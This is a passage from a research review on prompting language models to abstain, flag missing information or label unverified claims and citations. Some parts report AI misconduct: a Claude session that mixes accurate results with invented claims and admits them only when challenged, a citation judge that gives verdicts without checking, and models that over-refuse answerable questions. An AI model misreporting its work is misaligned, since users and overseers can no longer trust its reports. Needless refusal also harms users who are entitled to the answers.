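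Under I-CALM's point system, a model should answer only if it is at least 70% likely to be right. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed this rule would get at most 30% of its answers wrong. All three models exceeded that limit on PopQA. GPT-5 mini got 35.5% of its answers wrong, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 32.2% and Llama 3 8B 51.5%.

A model can miss the stated threshold either by ignoring the points or by following them with a poor estimate of its chance of being right. Zong and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 31 for Gemini and 50 for Llama. With gaps that large, Gemini and Llama could have applied the 70% rule correctly to their own ratings and still given too many wrong answers.

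GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, rated its confidence at 0.9 or higher for most of the answers it gave, including many wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% can have little effect on such a model.

### Do models follow the arithmetic?

If a model acts on the points, its coverage should depend on the threshold they imply. Zong and colleagues tried eight combinations of points without the principles, which makes this easy to check. A right answer always earned 1 point:

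| Points for an error | Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini coverage | GPT-4o mini coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 61.3% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| −1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

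GPT-4o mini answered almost the same share of the questions whether the scoring set the confidence threshold at 20% or 90%. This could be partly because it tended to rate its confidence very high. GPT-5 mini used much more of the confidence scale, so changing the threshold should have mattered more, but the share it answered fell by only 12 percentage points over the whole range of thresholds. At the 90% threshold, 40% of its answers were still wrong.

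Offering a reward for abstaining changed how often the model answered more than changing the size of the reward did. With 1 point lost for an error and no stated reward for abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 84.8% of the questions. A reward of 0.2 lowered this to 68.8%, and raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered it by only another 4 percentage points.

Another test shows that small differences between the rows mean little. Zong and colleagues multiplied all the points by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the threshold at 70%, but GPT-5 mini's coverage still varied between 64% and 69%. They interpret the modest variation as evidence that the model responds to the relative sizes of the payoffs. Coverage would also vary only modestly if the numbers had little effect on the model.

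More extreme payoffs separate these explanations better. Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time to a very large number, again with GPT-5 mini on PopQA and apparently without the principles:

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
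| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | about 43% | 28.5% |

The two approximate figures follow from the paper's reported error capture and correct-answer retention. For the first row, the table of extreme payoffs lists coverage of 56.4%, but the paper's full results give 68.9%, which agrees with the other columns.

A 100-point penalty should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering unless it was almost certain, but its coverage barely changed. A 40-point reward for abstaining had a large effect, and the model captured 78% of its errors instead of 48%. With that reward, the model should have abstained every time, however confident it was, because no answer could earn more than 1 point. But it still answered about 43% of the questions.

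One possible explanation is the prompt's wording. It told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly did not know, which conflicts with saying so to collect 40 points. A truthful model that knows the answer would give it. Payoffs of this kind therefore test whether a model follows the points or the ordinary meaning of "I don't know". A neutral reply such as "I pass" would avoid this conflict.

Two other studies of stated penalties, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by Wu and colleagues (2025) and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by Wang and colleagues (2026), always gave zero points for abstaining and varied the points for right or wrong answers. Zong and colleagues cite the second as evidence that models often fail to change how often they abstain even when the penalty for an error changes greatly, and their own result with the 100-point penalty agrees.

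The four leading models on SimpleQA did respond to rising thresholds, and differences in the set-up may explain why. Zong and colleagues gave the points but not the threshold, and ran GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, so it had to work out the threshold with very little reasoning. Kalai and colleagues tested stronger models and left reasoning at its default. Neither group varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the prompt the same, so its effect is still uncertain.

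### The effect of tone

The five principles in I-CALM contain no numbers, but adding them changed GPT-5 mini's behavior more than most changes to the payoffs did. At the standard payoffs, the principles lowered its coverage from 68.9% to 56.4% and its wrong-answer share from 41.8% to 35.5%. Doubling the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 0.8, without the principles, lowered the wrong-answer share only to 40.0%.

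With the principles in place, a higher threshold no longer made the model more cautious. It answered 58.9% of the questions at a threshold of 60%, 56.4% at 70%, 59.1% at 80% and 60.5% at 90%.

Zong and colleagues also tested each principle alone. The wrong-answer shares, compared with 41.8% when the prompt had no principles, were:

| Principle | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 37.9% |
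| Treat all topics with respect and humility | 37.9% |
| Make no assumptions without evidence | 36.5% |
| Be responsible for your words | 39.5% |
| Honor reason, clarity and understanding | 38.3% |

Only the principle about evidence comes close to a rule for when to abstain, and it had the largest effect. But a general appeal to humility did almost as well, which suggests the model was responding partly to a serious, careful tone. Some of these differences may also be noise from the wording, because multiplying the points by ten lowered the wrong-answer share to 39.1% without changing the threshold. The 6-point drop from all five principles together is less likely to be noise.

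For GPT-5 mini, then, the points worked more as general encouragement to be careful than as a rule. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" may well get fewer wrong answers, but can't assume that 90% of the answers the model does give will be right. Moon's result for OLMo 3 7B shows that an explicit percentage doesn't guarantee this either.

Another option is to ask the model for a confidence rating and let ordinary software apply the threshold. Zong and colleagues tested this by ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the highest-rated ones until coverage matched I-CALM's. The software did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of the answers wrong compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. The two methods were nearly equal for Gemini, at 33.0% and 32.2%. I-CALM did better for Llama, with 51.5% wrong compared with 57.1% for the software.

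The paper's main claim is that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% over this method, averaged across the three models. J changed by −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

Software can also correct for confidence ratings that are too high. A developer who has a set of questions with known answers can set the cutoff using the model's actual error rate at each rating. If only 70% of the answers rated at 95% confidence are right, the cutoff must be 95% to meet a 70% standard. Zong and colleagues describe a version of this procedure with a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong answers, provided that later questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

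## Does the clause work when the question has no answer or the document does not contain it?

Points and thresholds require a model to judge its own chance of being right. But when a question has no answer, or the supplied document doesn't contain one, abstaining is correct however much the model knows. The model can often tell this from the prompt, too. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for a termination date it doesn't mention, the model can find that the date is missing by reading the contract instead of judging the limits of its memory.

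A permission clause should work better on questions that have no answer, or whose answer is not in the document, than on trivia about obscure people. It should also cause the model to withhold fewer correct answers, provided the model can distinguish these questions from answerable ones. A test can check this only if it includes both kinds.

### A hint that the passage may lack the answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open models passages and questions about them from three collections. SQuAD 2.0 has answerable and unanswerable questions that people wrote about single paragraphs. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and for the unanswerable cases the researchers paired a query with a paragraph from the right article that resembled the query but that annotators had not marked as containing the answer.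 MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and for the unanswerable ones at least one of those paragraphs was missing.

The plain prompt only asked for an answer. The other prompt added a hint, usually "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." The abstention score is F1, which combines precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained):

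F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Hint | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | no | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | yes | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | no | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | yes | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | no | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | yes | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| Always abstaining | – | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

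The hint raised every score. Flan-T5 gained 80 points on Natural Questions, but that gain is less impressive because 69% of the questions used were unanswerable. The last row, calculated from the number of questions of each kind, shows that a model that always abstained would have scored 81.6, only 4 points less than Flan-T5 with the hint. The results on SQuAD 2.0 are better evidence that the models abstained on the right questions.

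The hint lowered scores on the answerable questions. Slobodkin and colleagues scored each answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer. With the hint, the average score across the three models and three collections fell from 81 to 74. The decrease was 2 points for Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 16 points for OPT-IML on Natural Questions.

Another reason to be careful with the 80-point figure is that some of the "errors" the hint prevented were probably not inventions. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, considered this version of Natural Questions for a larger collection but rejected it because many of the queries could be answered without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and gave a true answer from memory would have counted as failing to abstain.

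Slobodkin and colleagues had first tried three versions of the hint on 400 questions from each collection. These are the percentages that the models handled correctly, averaged over the three models, where abstaining counts as correct on an unanswerable question:

| Condition in the hint | Required reply | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage doesn't allow an answer | "unanswerable" | 83.7 | 64.2 | 53.8 |
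| You don't know the answer | "IDK" | 64.7 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| There is no correct answer | "N/A" | 74.7 | 59.5 | 63.3 |

The "don't know" version did worst for every model on every collection. It refers to the model's own knowledge, while the other two refer to the passage or the question. The required reply also changed between versions, so the unusual "IDK" may explain part of the difference.

The early GPT-3 users used worked examples to teach the model when to abstain, but for these later models a plain instruction had a larger effect. With two answerable examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 had an abstention score of 13.6 on MuSiQue. Making one of the examples unanswerable raised the score to 51.3, and adding the hint to the instructions instead raised it to 74.2. Doing both gave 75.4.

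### Documents on the right topic

Many products search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the search fails, it tends to return text that is on the right topic but lacks the answer.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested models on questions based on recent news, which the models were unlikely to know from training. Each question came with five related documents, none of which contained the answer. The researchers instructed the model to reply with a set sentence about insufficient information if the documents did not contain the answer.

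ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, produced the set sentence for only 25% of the English questions. When the researchers had ChatGPT judge whether each reply declined to answer, however it was worded, the figure rose to 45%, the best result among the six models. On the Chinese questions, the two figures were 5% and 43%. A search for the set sentence alone would have missed many of the abstentions.

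ChatGLM2-6B, one of the smaller models, answered that Germany won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, using information about the 2018 Games. The correct answer was Norway. This error is more a misreading than an invention, and a clause about missing information can't prevent it if the model mistakes other information for the answer.

Chen and colleagues did not also ask the questions without the clause, so their results show how often it failed in 2023 but not how many wrong answers it prevented.

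Later models can miss far fewer gaps, though sometimes because they abstain too readily. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models had answered correctly from a supplied text. Four of the tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, then introduced a defect into the text or the question, such as removing a necessary fact, adding a contradiction, or asking for a city's average income when the text gave only two people's salaries. Some changes were so minor that the model being tested should still have answered. It was instructed either to answer or to give a code for the type of defect.

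Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal score on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% when the question came with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score on that harder test, at 47.4%.

These scores understate how often the models refused to answer, because a refusal counted as correct only if its code named the right defect. A model that replied "contradictory" when a fact was missing got no credit. GPT-4o often named the wrong defect, but it answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, which is an excellent result for someone who only wants to avoid invented answers.

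But GPT-4o also refused to answer more than 60% of the questions it should have. All of those questions contained a deliberate minor flaw, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary text. A strict clause may still make GPT-4o unhelpful with messy documents, where small ambiguities are common.

A stated confidence threshold would probably have prevented few of these mistakes. When Muhamed and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence, over 73% of the responses had the highest rating, but accuracy was only 40% to 69%.

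### Adding and removing the instruction

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) isolates the instruction more directly with a small test. Hintsanen gave three OpenAI models 50 questions, with and without an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Ten questions were answerable from the supplied text, ten came with empty or irrelevant text, ten with related text that lacked the answer, and ten with two contradictory sources. The last ten were unanswerable but came with a demand for a confident reply.

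| Model | Wrong or unsupported answers, no instruction | With instruction | Needless abstentions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

The instruction made the clearest difference when sources conflicted. GPT-4o mini chose one source's claim in all ten of these cases without the instruction and abstained in all ten with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's three remaining errors were one wrong answer to an answerable question and two failures to abstain, apparently both on questions with conflicting sources.

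The study used so few questions that the exact rates are very uncertain. Zero errors on 40 unanswerable questions could still mean a true error rate of up to about 9%. One needless abstention in ten, which Hintsanen reports as 10%, could mean a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Hintsanen also wrote the questions for the study, tried only one wording of the instruction and tested only OpenAI models, all already old by 2026.

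A second test used 100 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and supplied no text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, while GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a correct one based on the model's training. The test therefore measures how well a model follows a rule against answering without documents. The stronger models followed it every time, so they also withheld any correct answers they could have given.

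Without the instruction, all three models had a 0% abstention rate on the 100 questions. This comparison is also less informative than it looks, because a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with "abstain", a word that a model has little reason to use unless the prompt asks for it.

### False premises, missing details and unknowable facts

A question can lack an answer even when no document comes with it. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers this wider range with 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The sets also include answerable questions, and the researchers used them to test 20 models.

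Abstention here includes more than saying "I don't know". A reply also counts if the model asks for missing information, such as a weight, warns that its information could be out of date, or corrects a false premise. For example, if someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the model can reply that leopards don't have wings.

The difficulty depends greatly on what is wrong with the question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose average was close to those of much larger ones:

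| Why the model should abstain | Questions on which it did |
|---|---|
| The facts may have changed since training | 95% |
| The user's meaning is unclear | 82% |
| Nobody knows the answer | 79% |
| The answer depends on personal views | 73% |
| The context lacks necessary details | 69% |
| The question has a false premise | 53% |

Questions about unknowable facts are relatively easy for models to handle, perhaps because they often look unusual. For example, a question about the host of the 2050 Olympics contains a future date. But a false premise can appear in an ordinary question, and the model has to detect the mistake before it starts to answer.

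Models can do much worse with missing details than the 69% average suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the patient information from one set of medical questions, leaving only the questions and their answer options. The models almost never abstained. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged them to pick an option.

Bigger models were not much better at abstaining. Averaged over all the question sets, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, the 70-billion model on 64% and the 405-billion model on 68%. GPT-4o abstained on 69%, and the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, on 71%.

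Llama 3.1 8B classified every model's replies, including its own, as abstentions or not. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real. Its prompt also indicated whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced doubtful cases.

The researchers then added a long system prompt, which is standing instructions that the user doesn't see. It instructed the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The model was also to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, lacked details or made a false assumption, and to choose from a list of options only if it had enough information. The prompt also gave the model's knowledge cutoff date and stated that the model had no personal opinions.

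This prompt made both standard and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without a significant loss of precision. But it does much more than give the model permission to abstain. It also describes most of the situations in the test and supplies a date that helps with questions about recent events. The experiment doesn't show which lines mattered, or whether the prompt would help with a defect it doesn't mention.

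Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it addresses the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. Still, the improvement suggests that some failures occurred because the models had not been told to look for defects. More recent work on mathematics is consistent with this. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) found that warning models that a problem might be unsolvable made them abstain more often on unsolvable problems, with little effect on solvable ones.

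### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This should help them notice that a detail is missing, but AbstentionBench points the other way. Two of the reasoning models are further-trained versions of standard models in the same test, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
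|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training improved accuracy by 3 and 5 percentage points but reduced correct abstention by 20 and 28 points. The same happened in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. The models often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

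In *AbstentionBench*, allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, while abstention stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also describes reasoning models that recognize an unsolvable problem internally but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for correct answers teaches models to answer definitively. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the effect. They compared the released versions of the Tülu 3 models from successive training stages. The stage that used such rewards lowered correct abstention by only 1 or 2 points on average. The DeepSeek model in the table learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, so rewards could have affected it only indirectly.

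The large losses also come from only two pairs of models, both released by early 2025. OpenAI's o1, an early commercial reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. Muhamed and colleagues later tested models on supplied documents and found that more reasoning brought no improvement. A reasoning model may still need a permission clause, so developers should test it on unanswerable questions as well as difficult ones.

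### Why a planted falsehood is harder to catch than a gap

Suppose a patient's notes give the result of a blood test that doesn't exist, and a doctor asks a model what the result means. An instruction to report missing information doesn't apply, because the notes do contain a result. To respond well, the model must recognize that the test is fictitious and trust its own knowledge over the document, but prompts for working with documents usually instruct it to rely on the document instead.

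Chen and colleagues measured this problem by choosing questions that the models could already answer and changing facts in the related documents. Their prompt warned that the documents might contain errors. If the model found one, it was supposed to say so and give the correct answer.

Without any documents, ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly. With the altered documents, it answered 9% correctly and flagged an error in only about 8% of cases. In Chinese, its accuracy fell from 91% to 17%, and it flagged between 1% and 3% of the errors. Under the same instructions, ChatGPT had declined to answer 45% of the English questions when the documents lacked the answer. The two tests used different questions, but it declined to answer in the first test far more often than it flagged errors in the second, even though it usually answered the second test's questions correctly without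 documents.

A warning strong enough to make the model reject every document that disagrees with its memory would also make it reject true news. Developers supply documents because the model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To catch planted falsehoods without rejecting true news, the model has to judge which source is more reliable, and the clause gives it no new evidence for that judgment.

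Two contradictory documents are easier, because the model can see the conflict without knowing which one is right. That may be why GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all ten of Hintsanen's conflicting cases when instructed to. A separate filter did much worse on the same cases. It calculates how poorly supported an answer is:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

Here *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The filter blocks an answer if *S* is above 0.55.

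Without the instruction, the two GPT-4o models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, and the filter let through 70% of these answers. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for them, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give an *S* of 0.54, just below the limit. A falsehood in a single document would probably also pass, because the model can repeat it consistently and its words are in the text.

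Adding a second, independent source might therefore help more than a stronger warning, because it can contradict a false claim that would otherwise go unnoticed. Ten cases are weak evidence for this, and the second source would not help if it repeated the same mistake.

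## Does the label "unverified" work for single claims and citations in longer text?

On a short factual question, a model can either answer or abstain. A biography or report might contain 50 claims, three of them invented. If the model declines to write the text, the reader also loses the other 47. Many users therefore let the model write it but tell it to mark the claims it can't verify.

### The Reality Filter and similar prompts

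One popular prompt of this kind, the "Reality Filter", spread through newsletters and social media from 2025. The Shift, a newsletter, compared it to "a truth serum". Users paste the prompt into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. It tells the model to say "I cannot verify this" when it can't verify something directly, and to begin sentences that contain unverified content with [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. Claims with words such as "prevent" or "guarantee" also need a label unless they have a source.

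Another of its rules undermines these labels by requiring the model to label the entire response if any part is unverified. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A model that applied the rule strictly would therefore put a warning on almost every long answer, without showing the reader which sentence to check.

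The website Mythos offers a similar prompt, the "Anti-Hallucination Protocol", whose author claims that it cuts false factual claims by 94% and eliminates fake citations. The only support for these figures is the author's personal impression, introduced with the phrase "In using this I have seen". The author doesn't report how many answers they examined, how many false claims the answers contained without the prompt, or how they identified those claims.

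Parts of the protocol could add unsupported statements. It suggests replacing claims that something cures or prevents a problem with "[UNVERIFIED] Some users report...", but the model may have no such reports. It also offers the reply "This is not in my training data", although a model can't search its training data to check.

In *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, the writer Rohit Bhargava concedes that such prompts work "sometimes" but argues that "there is really no such thing as a reality filter". He gives no test results either, and his examples are about a different problem, chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, such as a man's belief that he lives in a simulation.

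### What "unverified" can mean

Without search or documents, the tag [Unverified] can only reflect the model's confidence. But "I cannot verify this" can also mean that nobody could check the claim as written. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with longer answers, counts a claim as verifiable if it is specific, objective and factual. A sentence about "the war" fails this test if it doesn't identify the war. A claim about Adam Kalai's birthday passes, even though DeepSeek-V3 had no way to look it up. A reader should ask for a clearer claim if the wording is too vague to check, look up the fact if the model couldn't, and treat the answer with suspicion if the model's confidence is low. The tag [Unverified] doesn't show which of these cases applies.

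Even after a database search, the label "unverified" can cover both real and invented references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) used software to look up 17,443 model-written references in two scholarly databases. They labeled partial matches "unresolved". Of the 35 unresolved references they checked by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained undecided.

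### Do the warnings fall on the wrong claims?

An "unverified" label helps only if the marked claims are wrong more often than the unmarked ones. Yona and colleagues (2024) and the paper *MetaFaith* (2025) studied the related question of whether a model's hedges match its own confidence. A model can do well on that measure and still mislead readers by stating falsehoods without a hedge when it is confident in them.

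A single confidence score for a long answer can't show which parts are wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) illustrates this with the question "Who is George Orwell?" One method in the paper splits the answer into claims, generates five questions about each claim and averages the model's uncertainty over those questions. This gives every claim its own score, but an answer with 20 claims requires 100 extra questions.

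More selective hedging may not help much if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested this by rewriting different shares of responses to express uncertainty, starting with the least confident. It scored the results by how easily errors could be recognized. The best scores mostly came from rewriting nearly all the responses, whereas rewriting only some should have worked best if confidence had picked out the errors well. The test covered whole responses, so it is only indirect evidence about labels on single sentences.

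Models also tend to find fault too readily when asked about one item at a time. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed the statistics behind single claims, and all six criticized every claim, including the valid ones. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested whether four models could identify fabricated news passages one at a time. They flagged 92–100% of the fake articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages overall. If one passage in five were fake, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

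The same suspicion can disappear when the model has a larger task. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the models based their forecasts on the invented event when the fake article was among their sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models that saw a claim alongside three other sources gave it more weight when it came with impossible statistics. Explicit instructions to verify did not close the gap. A model writing a report under a general labeling rule is in a similar position, since it has to notice the problem while doing something else.

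These tests used text that the models had not written. Clarethium's *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated* reports a small experiment on the model's own writing. When the prompt included source material, 7.7% of the numbers were unsourced under the instruction "flag unsourced numbers", compared with 1.6% under "use only numbers from the source". Correctly flagged numbers may still have counted as unsourced, which would bias the comparison against flagging. One unnamed practitioner ran the experiment, and nobody else has repeated it.

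Clarethium also tested prompts without source material. The model gave 32.8 numbers per thousand words when the prompt only required a specific structure, and 10.0 when it demanded evidence and honesty. But the share of numbers that were unstable, meaning they changed when the model ran the same prompt again, rose from 78% to 91%. Unstable numbers fell from about 26 to 9 per thousand words only because the model gave fewer numbers overall. An unstable number isn't necessarily wrong, and in one comparison nearly half of them happened to match a real source.

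Length matters in biographies too. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of himself, a software researcher, and counted the errors. The prompt contained no permission clause. Of the 33 models in the full table, 13 made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine, including false awards. The shortest biography had no errors and the longest had at least ten. Another model replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name, which avoided errors but gave the reader no biographical information.

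### When a model reports that it has checked

If a model can search the web or open files, "verified" means that it checked the claim, but it can use the label without having checked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables from result files with three invented claims about a research project. The model misdescribed what one program did and based a list of likely criticisms on a structure it had not checked. It used the same confident tone throughout and admitted the inventions only after the user challenged inconsistencies. One session can't show how often this happens.

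*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) has a larger set of records. Naboulsi used a model with web search to judge whether 31,980 citations were real, and the model also recorded how much checking it had done. In about 4% of cases, it gave a verdict but recorded no checking. During one part of the run, this rose to 13%.

In the earliest part of the run, 91% of the verdicts the model gave without checking were "real", compared with 46% of all verdicts. The model may have recognized some of these works. It also reported that it hadn't checked, so these weren't false reports. But someone who saw only the verdict would assume that the model had looked the citation up.

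A model can also make mistakes when it does the checking. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence it needed to trace each one. The model accepted 95% of the 158 claims that human annotators could trace to the stated source. It also accepted 19 of the 53 they could not trace, so about one in nine of its approvals was wrong. The typical problem was a number attributed to the wrong source, which is hard to spot because the number is real.

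Adding a strict automatic checker made the approvals much more reliable. On a separate portion of the claims, the model and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. But they accepted only 54% of all the traceable claims, so many good claims went without the label "verified". A confidence threshold creates the same tradeoff for short answers.

For citations, what the check covered also matters. The librarian Tay points out that a verified citation proves that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence. Clarethium checked 23 model-written claims that cited organizations such as McKinsey and Gallup, and only two matched the source. One of the others described a study of 150 firms by the consultancy BCG as a study of 1,500, an error that someone could miss if they only searched for the study to confirm it exists.

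### Invented references

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers published at three conferences on language technology. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

Naboulsi's experiment included a direct test of giving models permission not to cite. He gave 900 questions about court rulings, scientific papers and medical research to 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones and a third about works that don't exist. In one version of the prompt, he added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation and that the model should say it was uncertain instead of guessing.

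| Addition to the question | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 0.87 |
| Uncertainty is better than a wrong citation | 31.9% | 0.46 |
| Give at least two citations | 66.6% | 1.48 |
| Write a long answer | 70.2% | 0.97 |

The permission clause cut the share of answers with a citation by more than half. Among the answers that still cited something, the average number of citations rose slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.4. This suggests that the clause mostly led models to omit all citations rather than drop individual doubtful ones. The effect was closer to abstaining on a short question than to labeling each claim.

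Fewer citations don't necessarily mean fewer invented ones. About a third of all answers contained at least one fabricated citation without the clause, and the share with it could be anywhere from zero to 32%, depending on which citations the models dropped. In one of Naboulsi's supplementary analyses, the estimate of the clause's effect on fabrication had too wide a margin of error to be useful. The counts also don't separate dropped citations that would have been invented from real ones the models could have given correctly, so they can't be used to measure how many errors the clause caught or how many correct answers it preserved.

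Asking for citations had a much clearer effect. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 39.5% to 68.9% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. Asking for a long answer raised it only to 47.1%. These figures are also approximate, because Naboulsi checked 60 of the judging model's "fabricated" verdicts by hand and agreed with only 48.

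For newer commercial models, the evidence consists of base rates for invented references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked the models to supply it in full. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses and declined to give a reference in 1.7%. The fabrication rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The task was unusually difficult because the original reference in 50 of the passages was itself fabricated.

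Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, by far the most of any model, and had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses. But 21.3% of the references it did give were invented, compared with only 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining made Opus 4.8 produce fewer false references overall, but a reader had less reason to trust a reference from it than one from Sonnet 4.5.

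For many of the remaining errors, a label on the whole reference would also fail to show which part is wrong. When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time but the author list only 52%. They usually gave the correct first author and invented the others.

Zhao and colleagues told four older models not to claim access to memorized training documents. They still asked for five references and did not tell the models they could say they had found no source. With this instruction, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the databases confirmed fell from 38.1% to 34.9%, and the share that were clear fabrications rose from 15.7% to 16.5%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The models also gave fewer document identifiers, which made their references harder to check without making them more accurate.

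Counting only invalid references can miss claims invented elsewhere in the text. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) compared 36 documents from four systems. Documents written under strict citation requirements had more invalid references, while those written from unconstrained prompts more often had unsupported claims in the prose. If a permission clause removes a fake reference but leaves the sentence it was meant to support, the reader may be no better informed.

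Search greatly changes how often models invent citations. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, 125 of ChatGPT's 177 citations were invented, compared with 10 of 334 from Perplexity, which searches the web, and none from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a much lower rate for ChatGPT, with 195 of 2,736 references invented, but fewer than half were correct in every detail. Differences in prompts, model versions and web access could all contribute to the gap. Tay reports that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent a reference, so readers using them mainly need to check whether the paper supports the claim.

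## What happens when the task pushes the model to produce an answer?
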